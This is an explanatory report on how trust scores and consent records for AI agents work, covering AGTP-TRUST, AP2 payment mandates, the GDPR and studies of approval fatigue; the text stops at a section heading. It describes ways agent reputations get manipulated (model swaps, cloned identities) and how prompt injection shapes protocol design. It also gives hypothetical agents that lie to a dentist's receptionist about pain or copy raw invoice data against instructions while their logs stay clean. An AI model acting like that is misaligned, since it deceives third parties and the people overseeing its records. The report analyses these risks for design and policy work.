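# Consent and trust scores for AI agents that deal with people: what they measure and how they can be manipulated

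## What trust scores and consent records for AI agents are

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as sending messages, buying things or changing files. A trust score is a number that an organisation computes from evidence about an agent, and that others use to decide what to let the agent do. A consent record is stored evidence that a person gave, limited or withdrew permission. Both are for people and companies that have to deal with an agent they cannot inspect themselves.

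In a hypothetical example, an AI agent works for a woman called Ruth. It reads her email, books appointments by writing to other people (her dentist's receptionist, a plumber, a colleague), and pays small bills. It has 10,000 logged actions and no recorded violations. Similar products exist. Meta launched an agent called Muse in September 2026 that can open other apps, send emails and make payments, according to The Paypers' *United Airlines restricts AI agents over security risks*.

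Ruth is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. The operator is the company that runs the agent. The issuer computes and publishes the score, and could be the operator, a software vendor, or an outside firm such as a credit bureau. The relying parties read the score and act on it, and would include Ruth's bank, the dentist's booking system and the power company's payment page.

A trust score mostly determines an agent's access, its spending limits, and how often a human has to approve its actions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would place low-trust agents under transaction caps and mandatory oversight and let agents with a high reputation work with little intervention. Some software already has such cut-offs. Microsoft (2026) published an open-source toolkit that scores agents from 0 to 1000, and a Japanese tutorial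 for it, *Agent Governance Toolkit の Agent Trust によるエージェント信頼性管理*, lists what each band allows: full access from 900, standard operations from 700, and restricted operations from 500. Below 500, the agent needs approval. In Microsoft's sample code, one agent requires another to score at least 700 before dealing with it. On such a scale, a few points could determine whether Ruth's agent pays the electricity bill alone or waits for her approval.

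Trust scores for AI agents come from an idea used in online marketplaces. eBay opened its Feedback Forum in 1996 so that buyers and sellers who had never met could rate one another, and it showed each user's running total beside their name. Open registries such as ERC-8004, which records agents' identities and feedback about them on a blockchain, take the same approach. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that these reputations are cheap to manipulate.

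The credit bureau Experian and the identity-verification firm Socure are among the companies offering agent scores in 2026. Experian (2026) announced Agent Trust, which includes a registry with "dynamic trust scoring", on 30 April, and The Paypers reported that it was still in development with no commercial date. Socure opened its Agent TrustScore to beta customers in October, according to Biometric Update's *Socure launches Agent Intelligence to verify who’s behind AI agents*. The Paypers' *Mastercard adds AI agent trust services to Agent Pay* describes Mastercard's new score as the probability that an AI agent started a transaction. A card issuer may well want to know this, but the score doesn't measure how the agent behaves.

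### Trust, trustworthiness and reputation

An agent's trustworthiness is how it will actually behave towards the people whose interests are at stake. Nobody can observe this directly, and a trust score should estimate it. Trust is an attitude, such as the confidence that Ruth or the bank has in her agent.

People can trust an agent on very little evidence. *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* (Riley, 2026) describes how millions of people adopted OpenClaw, an assistant that they run themselves and connect to their own accounts, while researchers found that 12 to 20% of the add-on "skills" in its repository and similar ones were malicious. Riley directs the Data Transfer Initiative, which runs a trust registry, so he has a stake in the conclusion that more registries would help, but OpenClaw's popularity and the malicious skills are real regardless.

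Some measurements called "trust" cover only the user's attitude toward the agent. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), an evaluator reads a log of an interaction and judges how much a user would trust the agent, based on qualities such as understandability and perceived technical competence. An agent with a clear, reassuring manner could score well and still forward the user's bank details to a stranger. Tomašev and colleagues use "trust calibration" to mean matching the trust someone places in an agent to its true capabilities.

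Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets for the task at hand. Ruth's bank might therefore refuse to let her agent move $5,000 even if the agent has an excellent reputation. A trust score is one issuer's summary of that history, often combined with other evidence. *AgentReputation* (2026) warns that a single reputation score lumps together different kinds of work. For example, most of the 10,000 actions in Ruth's log may have been opening emails, which is weak evidence of how the agent handles money.

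### Permission, consent and compliance

Permission is whatever the party in control of an account, a file or a website allows. Consent is a person's free, informed and specific agreement, which they can withdraw. A person can consent to something that the party in control forbids. On 11 November 2026, United announced that it would restrict unauthorised third-party personal agents on its own platforms and through travel agencies (United, 2026). A customer who freely gives her agent her password, with full understanding, still has no permission from the airline. Delta, by contrast, lets agents book through customers' authenticated accounts and holds the customers responsible for overseeing them, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*.

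United also has a reason beyond security, which is that flight check-in requires a human to acknowledge that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives. Ruth arguably cannot hand this step over to software, even if she wants to.

An agent can also have permission without consent, which is harder to notice. Suppose Ruth clicked "allow" on a screen that gave the agent her whole mailbox when she thought she was sharing only her calendar. The agent now has technical permission, but her consent to that access is doubtful at best. A mandate, which is a signed consent record with stated limits and an end date, can narrow this gap if she understood what she signed. It doesn't provide consent from her colleague, whose messages the agent also reads.

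Compliance means that the agent's logged actions stayed within the rules someone gave it. "No recorded violation" therefore depends on the rules and on what gets logged. If the agent tells the plumber that Ruth will be at the hospital on Tuesday, and no rule covers medical information, the action is logged as compliant.

Vendors tend to bundle these notions. Experian's *Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce* advertises a token that combines identity, consent and fraud risk "into a single tokenized signal". A shop that saw only a combined score could not tell whether a poor score meant a suspected thief or an honest customer who had not approved the purchase, and the two call for different responses. Socure also computes a composite score, but according to Biometric Update it returns the identity, authorisation and risk parts separately, so its clients can see which part caused a poor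 score.

### A verified identity and a good record are separate things

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), or AGTP-TRUST, carefully distinguishes identity from behaviour. It is an internet draft and belongs to a proposed protocol for agents, the Agent Transfer Protocol. Chris Hood of the company Nomotic submitted it as an individual. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, hosts drafts like this one but has not endorsed it. Version 03 is dated 30 October 2026 and expires on 3 May 2027. Hood calls it an early working draft with several parts still placeholders.

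In Hood's scheme, every agent has a trust tier and may also have a trust score. The tier records how strong the evidence of the agent's identity was at registration. Tier 1 requires cryptographic evidence, such as proof that the registering party controls the domain it claims. At Tier 2, the operator only asserts which organisation the agent belongs to. Tier 3 is for experiments. The score is a number from 0 to 1 that is meant to reflect the agent's behaviour, and new agents start between 0.40 and 0.60.

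In one of Hood's examples, a Tier 1 agent has a score of 0.30 because it has behaved badly, although everyone knows exactly whose agent it is. In the other, a Tier 2 agent has a strong record and a score of 0.85, but nobody has checked its identity. Ruth's agent, with its 10,000 clean actions, could easily be like the second. Under the draft, it would then be unable to pay her bills despite its high score, because a Tier 2 agent is limited to two query permissions until it obtains a further certificate.

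The tier and the score overlap more than Hood's definitions suggest. His inputs to the score include "provenance", which covers how the agent's identity was established, and he recommends that a low provenance value dominate the composite. An issuer that followed this advice would find it hard to give a Tier 2 agent a score of 0.85. So a relying party that checks the tier and then the score may count the same evidence twice.

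Authors also use these terms differently. *AI Identity* (2026) uses "identity" to mean the match between what an agent declares and what outsiders observe it doing, with a confidence score that falls as the two diverge. An agent that has good credentials but misbehaves has a weak identity in this sense, whereas in Hood's terms it has a strong identity and a low score.

### Whose interests a score should protect

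| Party | In the example | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Ruth | Her money, the privacy of her mail, her standing with the people the agent writes to |
| Affected third party | The receptionist, the plumber, the colleague, other patients | Their time, honest dealing, things they told Ruth in confidence |
| Operator | The company that runs the agent | Access to banks and shops, its name, claims against it |
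| Relying party | The bank, the dentist's practice, the power company | Fraud, disputed payments, good customers turned away |

An affected third party is anyone who did not appoint the agent but deals with it or is affected by it. These people are the easiest to leave out because they are usually neither the issuer's customers nor the agent's users.

Suppose the dentist has no free slot for ten days, and Ruth, who has a dull ache, would like to come sooner. Her agent tells the receptionist that she is in severe pain, and the receptionist moves another patient to make room. Ruth and the operator are satisfied, and her bank is unaffected, but the practice has changed its schedule because of a false claim and the other patient waits longer. If the log entry is "appointment booked", the agent now has 10,001 actions and no recorded violation, and a score based on that log holds steady or rises.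 Whether the score is accurate depends on whose interests it was supposed to track, which an issuer should decide before choosing a formula.

Ruth's interests can also conflict with the relying party's over the score itself. According to Biometric Update, the risk part of Socure's composite score draws on the history of the principal and the operator, so Ruth's agent could presumably score badly because of something in her own past. A bank may find that useful, but the score then partly rates a person, and a reader who takes it as a measure of only the agent's conduct will misread it.

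### The comparison with credit rating

Hood models agent scoring on credit bureaus and invites Experian, Equifax and TransUnion to enter the business. In credit, outside authorities give a person an identifier, such as a Social Security number. A bureau gathers evidence about that person from many independent sources, computes a score with a private formula, and passes it to lenders, who make their own decisions. Bureaus may score the same person differently. AGTP-TRUST copies each step. The agent gets a permanent identifier, signed activity records replace payment histories, and the issuer signs and timestamps the score.

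The draft specifies the format of the score but lets each issuer choose the formula. Hood describes the calculation as the provider's intellectual property, though he later recommends that issuers publish a description of their algorithm and weightings. A score of 0.78 from one issuer therefore may not mean the same thing as 0.78 from another. The draft also lets relying parties decide what a given score should allow.

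Much of this carries over sensibly to agents, including stable identifiers, signatures against forgery, and the freedom to choose among issuers. However, there is less independent evidence about agents than about borrowers. A lender that reports on a borrower has its own money at risk, whereas an agent's log may come from the company that runs the agent. Hood allows for reports from other agents and outside authorities but does not specify how anyone would collect them. A credit score also predicts a fairly definite event, whether the borrower will fall behind on payments. An issuer has no comparable event it could simply count to judge whether an agent behaves well towards the people it deals with.

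Hood seems optimistic in expecting the bureaus' procedures for disputes and corrections to transfer as well. A borrower has a reason to obtain her file and contest it, because the score is about her and a wrong one hurts her. The dental patient who lost his slot has no file and probably doesn't know that an agent was involved.

The largest difference is that a borrower remains the same person even if her job or habits change, while an agent's operator can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the name, identifier and log. Some designers intend this. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), for example, treats an agent's identity and memory as distinct from the model, which supplies "replaceable" reasoning. An operator can also give the same software a new name, whereas a borrower who defaults cannot so easily become someone else. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that reputation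 alone may fail to discipline an agent when a new identity is easy to get, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists cloned and model-swapped agents among the ways to get around reputation systems.

AGTP-TRUST has no rule for when an agent's model changes. It does have strict rules about the age of a score. For purchases, Hood recommends that a relying party accept only scores computed within the last 30 seconds. But the timestamp shows when the score was calculated, not when the agent took the actions behind it. If the operator switched Ruth's agent to a new model last night, an issuer could sign a score this morning that is only seconds old but is based on 10,000 actions the new model never took.

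## What a consent record contains and what it proves

To judge whether the 10,000 actions in Ruth's log were acceptable, an outsider has to know what she allowed. A consent record is the evidence of that. A good one would let an investigator at her bank work out what Ruth saw, what she approved, what the agent did with her approval, and whether she had changed her mind before it acted.

### How a record comes about

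Suppose Ruth wants her agent to pay her electricity bill every month. The operator's app first shows her a request, and the record should keep the exact wording. A log can record both "Allow payments?" and "Pay the power company up to $180 a month?" as "approved", but only the second request limits who gets paid and how much.

The request states the action, its purpose, the recipient, the limit and the expiry date. If any of these is missing, the record could allow something the person didn't agree to. If the power company also sells boiler insurance, a record that didn't state the purpose would let the agent buy a policy from the right company at a permitted price. A record without an expiry date would still be in force after Ruth moved house.

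Ruth then approves by a deliberate act, such as scanning her fingerprint on her phone, and the phone signs the terms. A digital signature is a value that software computes from a text and a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key and that the text has not changed since.

Each time the agent uses the permission, the operator adds a log entry that refers back to the record. If Ruth withdraws her permission, the record must show when, and everyone who relies on her approval must be told. Marking the permission as withdrawn in the app achieves little if her bank still accepts a signed copy that is valid until January.

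Ruth's full record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Ruth, customer 20815 |
| Agent | Identifier and public key of her agent |
| Request shown | "Pay the power company for my home electricity, up to $180 once a month, until 31 January 2027?" |
| Action | Pay a bill |
| Purpose | Electricity at her home address |
| Recipient | The power company |
| Limit | $180 per payment, one payment a month, six payments in all |
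| Validity | 3 August 2026 to 31 January 2027 |
| Approval | 3 August 2026, 19:42, fingerprint on her phone |
| Signature | Made with the key on her phone, over all the fields above |
| Uses | 17 August, $96.20; 16 September, $88.75; 16 October, $104.10 |
| Withdrawal | 2 November 2026, 08:15, in the app |

All three payments fit the terms. A fourth on 16 November could have the right recipient and amount, and only the last row would show that Ruth no longer allowed it. An issuer that checked payments against the limits but didn't check for withdrawals would count it as compliant. The last two rows are weaker evidence than the others because the operator writes them after Ruth has signed, so her signature can't cover them.

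### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open protocol for purchases by AI agents. Google created it, and the standards work is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the rules, and its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* adds field lists, examples and an account of possible attacks. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, but this is weak evidence of use, and the project's own sample code runs on mock payment providers. Articles from around the launch describe "intent" and "cart" mandates, which version 0.2 has replaced.

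Version 0.2 has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the companies that handle the money what the agent may pay. Either type can be closed, authorising one particular transaction, or open, listing conditions for a later one.

The agent drafts the mandates, but a "trusted surface" must collect the signature. This is a screen that runs on deterministic code, with no language model. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker, including the user's own.

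When Ruth is present, the merchant signs the final basket, with its items and price. Her agent drafts two closed mandates for that basket, one for checkout and one for payment, and passes them to the trusted surface, which displays them, authenticates Ruth and signs. Both mandates contain a hash of the signed basket. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text, so neither mandate will fit a different basket. The agent takes the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and receives a payment token. It then sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which carries the shopping messages around AP2, also requires the checkout mandate to include the merchant's signature, so that the signature from the buyer's side covers it too.

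If Ruth will be away, she signs open mandates in advance. These contain her conditions and the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. Once the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. In one example from the documentation, a user allows an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from one shop for up to $200 within an hour. The agent signs a $199 purchase less than 20 seconds later.

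The merchant then uses ordinary code to check that the signatures are valid and link the closed mandate to the open one, that the hash matches the basket it is about to sell, and that the basket meets every condition in the open checkout mandate. If the software doesn't recognise a condition, it must treat that condition as failed. The merchant can then return an error that brings Ruth back to approve the purchase herself. The spending limits are in the payment mandate, which the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network check. The agent shows each party only the conditions that party needs, so the merchant may never see everything Ruth signed.

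Most of Ruth's electricity record would fit into AP2, which has standard conditions for the payee, amount, frequency, number of payments and dates, but no standard field for the purpose. AP2's rules on repeated payments also seem to conflict. One condition lets an agent reuse an open payment mandate every month, but the specification forbids presenting an open mandate again unless the verifier rejected the previous attempt. The designers presumably intend monthly payments as an exception, but implementers would have to guess this.

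Amounts can also be misread. AP2 defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but one example in the documentation gives it as 100.50. Software that read this as cents would turn a limit of about $100 into a limit of about one dollar. The documentation doesn't specify whether the total budget is in dollars or cents.

Withdrawal is the weakest part. The documentation recommends short expiry times, notifications and a way to manage active mandates through the shopping agent, but it defines no message Ruth could use to tell a merchant or her bank that she has withdrawn a mandate. Cancellation therefore depends largely on the agent, which the documentation treats as a potential attacker, so Ruth might do better to block her card.

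Card companies are working on similar records. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (October 2026) reports that EMVCo, the technical body behind the standards for chip cards, is developing a way for the parties to a card payment to see what the consumer authorised. EMVCo has published a draft for feedback. Mastercard has tested its own format, Verifiable Intent, in a live purchase. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that an agent bought a cup of coffee on instructions the consumer had given in advance. The purchase shows that the parts can work together, but not how the record would hold up in a dispute.

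### Consent receipts and audit trails

A mandate covers a purchase, but there is an older format for consent to the use of personal data. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 27560, *Privacy technologies — Consent record information structure* (2023), describes a record that the organisation keeps and a "consent receipt" that it gives to the person. The receipt is a good idea for agents too, because if the operator later claimed that Ruth had agreed to $1,800 a month, she could produce a copy showing $180.

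The specification defines what information to record but no protocol for exchanging it, so two companies could both follow it and still be unable to read each other's receipts automatically. Its receipts document an agreement about data, whereas a merchant's software uses an AP2 mandate to decide whether a sale may go ahead. StandICT.eu's *Privacy technologies* listed the specification as under revision in July 2026.

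Neither a receipt nor a mandate stops an operator from rewriting its log of what the agent did afterwards. Proposed audit-trail formats for agents address this with a hash chain. Each log entry *e* gets a hash that software computes from the entry together with the hash before it:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If the operator changes Ruth's September payment from $88.75 to $188.75, the hash of that entry changes. The October entry, which depends on that hash, then no longer matches. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

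The method has two limits. First, an operator that holds the entire log can change the September entry and recompute every later hash, leaving a chain that looks intact. To prevent this, someone outside the company has to keep a copy of a recent hash, or the operator has to publish one regularly. Second, a chain protects only the entries it contains. If the agent told the plumber about Ruth's hospital visit but the operator's software never logged the message, the record is incomplete even though the chain is intact.

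### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) sets a higher standard for consent than any of these formats can enforce. Consent is one of several legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. When a company relies on it, Article 4(11) requires that the consent be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and that the person express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action.

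Article 7 of the European Union regulation adds further conditions:

- The controller, meaning the party that decides why and how to use the data, must be able to demonstrate that the person consented.
- If the request is part of a longer written declaration, it must stand out clearly from the rest and use plain language.
- The person may withdraw at any time, and the controller must tell them so beforehand. Withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. It doesn't make the earlier use of the data unlawful.
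- Anyone who judges whether consent was free must pay close attention to whether a service depended on consent to uses of data that the service didn't need.

The last condition matters for agents because the more they can read, the more useful they are and the more valuable they are to their operators. If the operator refused to pay Ruth's bills unless she also let it analyse her mail for advertising, she might well tap "allow". The record would be complete and the signature valid, but there would be serious doubt that she consented freely.

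If Ruth can start the mail analysis with one tap but has to write to customer service to stop it, the operator breaches the rule on withdrawal, however good its records are. A designer should therefore build the withdrawal screen along with the approval screen.

A payment mandate isn't automatically consent under the GDPR. The operator may use Ruth's payment details because it needs them to carry out its contract with her, in which case the GDPR's conditions for consent don't apply to that use. Those conditions are still a sensible test for any record meant to show a person's agreement. A record can be strong evidence that someone took a clear action on specific terms. It can also help show that the person was informed if it preserves the request, but it contains very little evidence of whether they were free to refuse.

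### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that a particular key was used to sign a particular text. It does not reliably prove when, though designers often claim that it does. In AP2, the field for the time of creation is optional, and whoever creates the mandate fills it in. A reliable time requires a timestamp from an outside party, or at least a receipt from the merchant soon afterwards.

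The signing key may not be Ruth's either. AP2 allows two arrangements. In the first, Ruth holds a digital credential from an outside body, such as her bank, and signs with that credential's key. In the second, the merchant trusts the agent's provider, which obtains her approval on its own screen and then signs with its own key. The second is simpler because Ruth needs no credential, but the signature is then the provider's assurance that she agreed. AP2 requires the provider to keep this key out of the agent's reach. A bank investigating a complaint against the provider should check which arrangement applied, because in the second the main evidence comes from the company under investigation.

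Even if Ruth signed with her own key, the signature doesn't prove that she read the text, understood it or was free to refuse. She may have approved it while getting off a train. We can learn how common this is from experiments on how people approve prompts, but not from an individual record. The agent also drafted the text and could have worded it to win her approval.

AP2's mandates and receipts can show what text the trusted surface signed and, if it worked properly, displayed. The specification's description of them as evidence, in a dispute, of what the user and the other parties "saw" is too strong. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) covers a related problem, raised at a conference by Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells biometric identity checks. An agent can show that someone authenticated it with a valid passkey even though nobody has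 verified what that person specifically intended. A better biometric check would give more certainty that Ruth was the one who approved, but not that she wanted this particular purchase.

A signature also can't show that she would agree to something the agent does later. That problem grows as more time passes between the approval and the action.

### A broad mandate and an unforeseen purchase

Suppose Ruth signs an open mandate for her agent to look after the house while she travels. It allows one purchase a week of up to $300, from any shop, for 12 weeks. In the fifth week, a neighbour emails that the stairwell smells damp, and the agent buys a dehumidifier for $280. The purchase meets every condition, so every check succeeds.

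Ruth arguably consented. She chose a broad mandate so that nobody would have to ask her, and delegation would be pointless if she had to foresee every purchase. But consent is supposed to be specific, and she approved a price range rather than a dehumidifier. The answer seems to depend on how close the purchase is to what she had in mind when she signed. A plumber's bill for a burst pipe would be close, the dehumidifier is doubtful, and a games console at the same price would clearly be too far from what she intended.

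To make that judgement, an investigator would need to know what Ruth had in mind, and AP2 preserves little of it. One example in the documentation is an instruction to buy two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. A standard condition covers the price, but someone would have to list the acceptable seats one by one or define a new condition to cover "near the main stage". None of the standard fields holds the user's original words. If the agent bought two seats behind a pillar for $990 under a mandate that limited only the price, the record would show an authorised purchase.

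According to AP2's documentation, the conditions keep the worst-case loss "strictly bounded". This is true, but the size of the bound depends on what the user signed. Ruth's mandate limits each purchase to $300, which comes to $3,600 over 12 weeks. To limit the total, she would need a separate budget condition.

A designer can narrow the gap by keeping the purpose in Ruth's own words, adding a total budget and asking her to approve unusual purchases. A shop can also require her to confirm if it isn't sure that an item meets her request. But every extra question takes attention, and Ryan Galluzzo of the US standards agency NIST warned at the same conference about "consent exhaustion".

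### A task passed to a second agent

Suppose Ruth's agent hands the electricity bill to a second agent, run by another company, that specialises in finding billing errors. The second agent finds an error, gets the bill reduced to $91 and prepares to pay it.

Under AP2, the second agent can't pay in its own name, because Ruth's open mandate contains the first agent's key. The first agent could sign whatever the second one prepares. The payment would go through, but the record would show only the first agent, even though another company had read Ruth's bill and decided what to pay. If the first agent lent out its key instead, the record would be false. The specification notes that agents could in principle pass mandates to one another but puts this outside its scope.

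A proper delegation chain would need a signed link for each handover. Ruth authorises her agent to pay up to $180 and to use a helper. Her agent signs a narrower mandate that names the second agent's key and allows, say, $120. The power company or the bank checks that each link after the first is signed with the key named in the previous link and grants no more than that link does. The $91 payment is within the second agent's $120 limit, which is within Ruth's $180. AP2's verification rules already require software to evaluate the conditions in every open mandate in a chain, so the structure could probably be extended to cover handovers between agents.

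Even a valid chain would not prove that Ruth knew which company would see her address and electricity use, because she may have agreed only to "a helper". It also would not ensure that, if she withdraws her consent, the withdrawal reaches the second agent and any agent it passed the task to.

The body of law on delegation offers only partial guidance because, as Biometric Update reported, it was written with estate agents and other human representatives in mind. NIST is still collecting requirements for establishing that a person has delegated a task to an agent and for tracing what follows. Until a standard exists, a relying party that sees only the first agent's signature shouldn't assume that the first agent did the work.

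### A recipient who never agreed to anything

Ruth's agent writes to the plumber. He replies with his mobile number and says he can't come on Thursday because he is having an operation. The agent stores the message and uses it to plan the appointment. Ruth has approved all of this, but the plumber hasn't approved any of it.

Ruth can't consent on the plumber's behalf. The GDPR defines consent as a person's agreement to the use of data "relating to him or her", so she can agree only to the use of her own data. Under the regulation, the plumber is also a data subject with his own rights, not a "third party".

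Missing consent doesn't by itself make the agent's conduct unlawful. The GDPR exempts individuals who use data for purely personal or household purposes, which probably covers Ruth when she arranges a repair. The exemption doesn't cover the operator, because it is a company. The operator may be acting on Ruth's behalf if it only stores the plumber's messages so that her agent can book a visit. But if it also uses them to improve its products, it is deciding on a purpose of its own and needs a legal ground for that, which could be something other than consent.

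Someone reading or scoring the record should therefore check separately whether Ruth authorised the message and on what basis the operator uses the plumber's reply. A mandate can show whether Ruth authorised the message. To show the basis for using the reply, a record could state whose data the agent handled, on what legal ground, and whether the agent told the plumber that he was dealing with software. The reply itself doesn't establish that basis, since the plumber may have thought he was writing to Ruth.

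## Whether recorded approvals show real agreement

Suppose Ruth's agent has asked her permission 1,000 times and she has approved 970 requests. Her phone signed every approval, so the consent records are in order. An issuer might well count this 97% approval rate toward the agent's trust score, reasoning that someone who keeps agreeing must be happy with what the agent does.

Such a high rate has at least three possible explanations. The agent may ask only for things that Ruth finds acceptable. She may trust it after months of good service and look closely only at requests that seem odd. Or she may have stopped reading the requests and be tapping "allow" to dismiss the screen. Only the first explanation justifies a better score. If Ruth approves out of trust, her approvals mostly reflect what the agent did in earlier months, and if she has stopped reading, they are hardly evidence about the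 agent.

The approval rate can't tell these cases apart. Let *u* be the share of requests that Ruth would not want if she read them, *c* the share of those unwanted requests that she refuses, and *f* the share of acceptable requests that she refuses by mistake. Then:

refusal rate = u × c + (1 − u) × f

Her refusal rate is 3%, and one equation can't determine three unknowns. Even if she never refuses by mistake, very different combinations fit:

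| Explanation | Unwanted requests per 1,000 | Refused | Unwanted but approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for acceptable things and Ruth reads each request | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Ruth trusts the agent and checks only what looks odd | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Ruth has stopped reading | 300 | 30 | 270 |

Each of these explanations probably applies to some people some of the time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that how closely software practitioners monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and practical matters such as time and fatigue.

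### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

The most direct evidence comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives its evidence for changing a default setting in its coding agent. Claude Code writes and runs programs on a developer's computer, and by default it used to ask before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for individual and team subscribers to "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

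The company hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

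In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The agent may have improved, or its users may have come to trust it more or read less, but the two figures don't show which. However, users don't approve everything the agent shows them. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work.

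Many users have also stopped the prompts from appearing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule giving standing permission for certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) to run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for tools such as Python that Anthropic considers practically as broad. At some point, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

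Standing permissions make an approval rate harder to interpret because the rate leaves out the actions they cover. If Ruth tapped "don't ask again" for messages to tradespeople, her agent could send the plumber 50 messages without changing her approval rate. An issuer should therefore count actions under a standing permission separately from those the person approved one by one.

Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces permission prompts, so a poor result for human reviewers supported its case. The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers whose own files were at risk might have read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

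The decline from 17% to 5% is also weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts, which would help show how many of the 143 refusals came from reading the prompt.

Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how risky their work was. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

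The exact figure of 13.6% probably doesn't apply to Ruth's agent. Even given these objections, though, the figure would have to be very far off before the testers' approvals looked like careful decisions.

### What independent studies found

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites two older studies that found the same problem with earlier consent screens. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to the permission screen when installing an app, and few understood it.

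Experiments with cookie banners show that the design of a consent request affects how people answer. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), preselecting "Do Not Agree" roughly doubled the odds that people chose it, and making "Agree" harder to select multiplied the odds of refusal by about two and a half. An approval rate therefore partly measures the design of the screen, which the operator controls.

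Many people who use AI agents also report approving actions without close review. In a study of 16 users, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only 3 read consent prompts carefully and that 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote.

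Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more freely, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

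Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't always help, because many prompts leave out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

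Two experiments measured approvals directly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the actions the task required and 40.3% of those that went beyond it. Yan had no company or university sponsor, so Anthropic's conflict of interest doesn't apply to this study.

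Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 91.7% of the harmless requests and 55.0% of the unsafe ones. Some of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send it. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the prompt has no reason to refuse.

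| Study | What participants were doing | Bad requests | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding, with prompts along the way | 1 per session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Only judging requests | 6 of 12 | 55.0% |
| Yan, every action needs approval | Only supervising an agent | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |

Anthropic's testers approved far more bad requests than the people in Yan's study, even though Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous and Yan's unwanted actions included some as minor as buying $12 of travel insurance. The requests differed too much for an exact comparison, but a likely reason is that people judge requests reasonably well when judging is their whole job and bad requests are common, and much worse when a rare bad request interrupts other work. Ruth approves requests between meetings and on trains, so her situation is closer to that of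 Anthropic's testers.

### Fewer and larger requests

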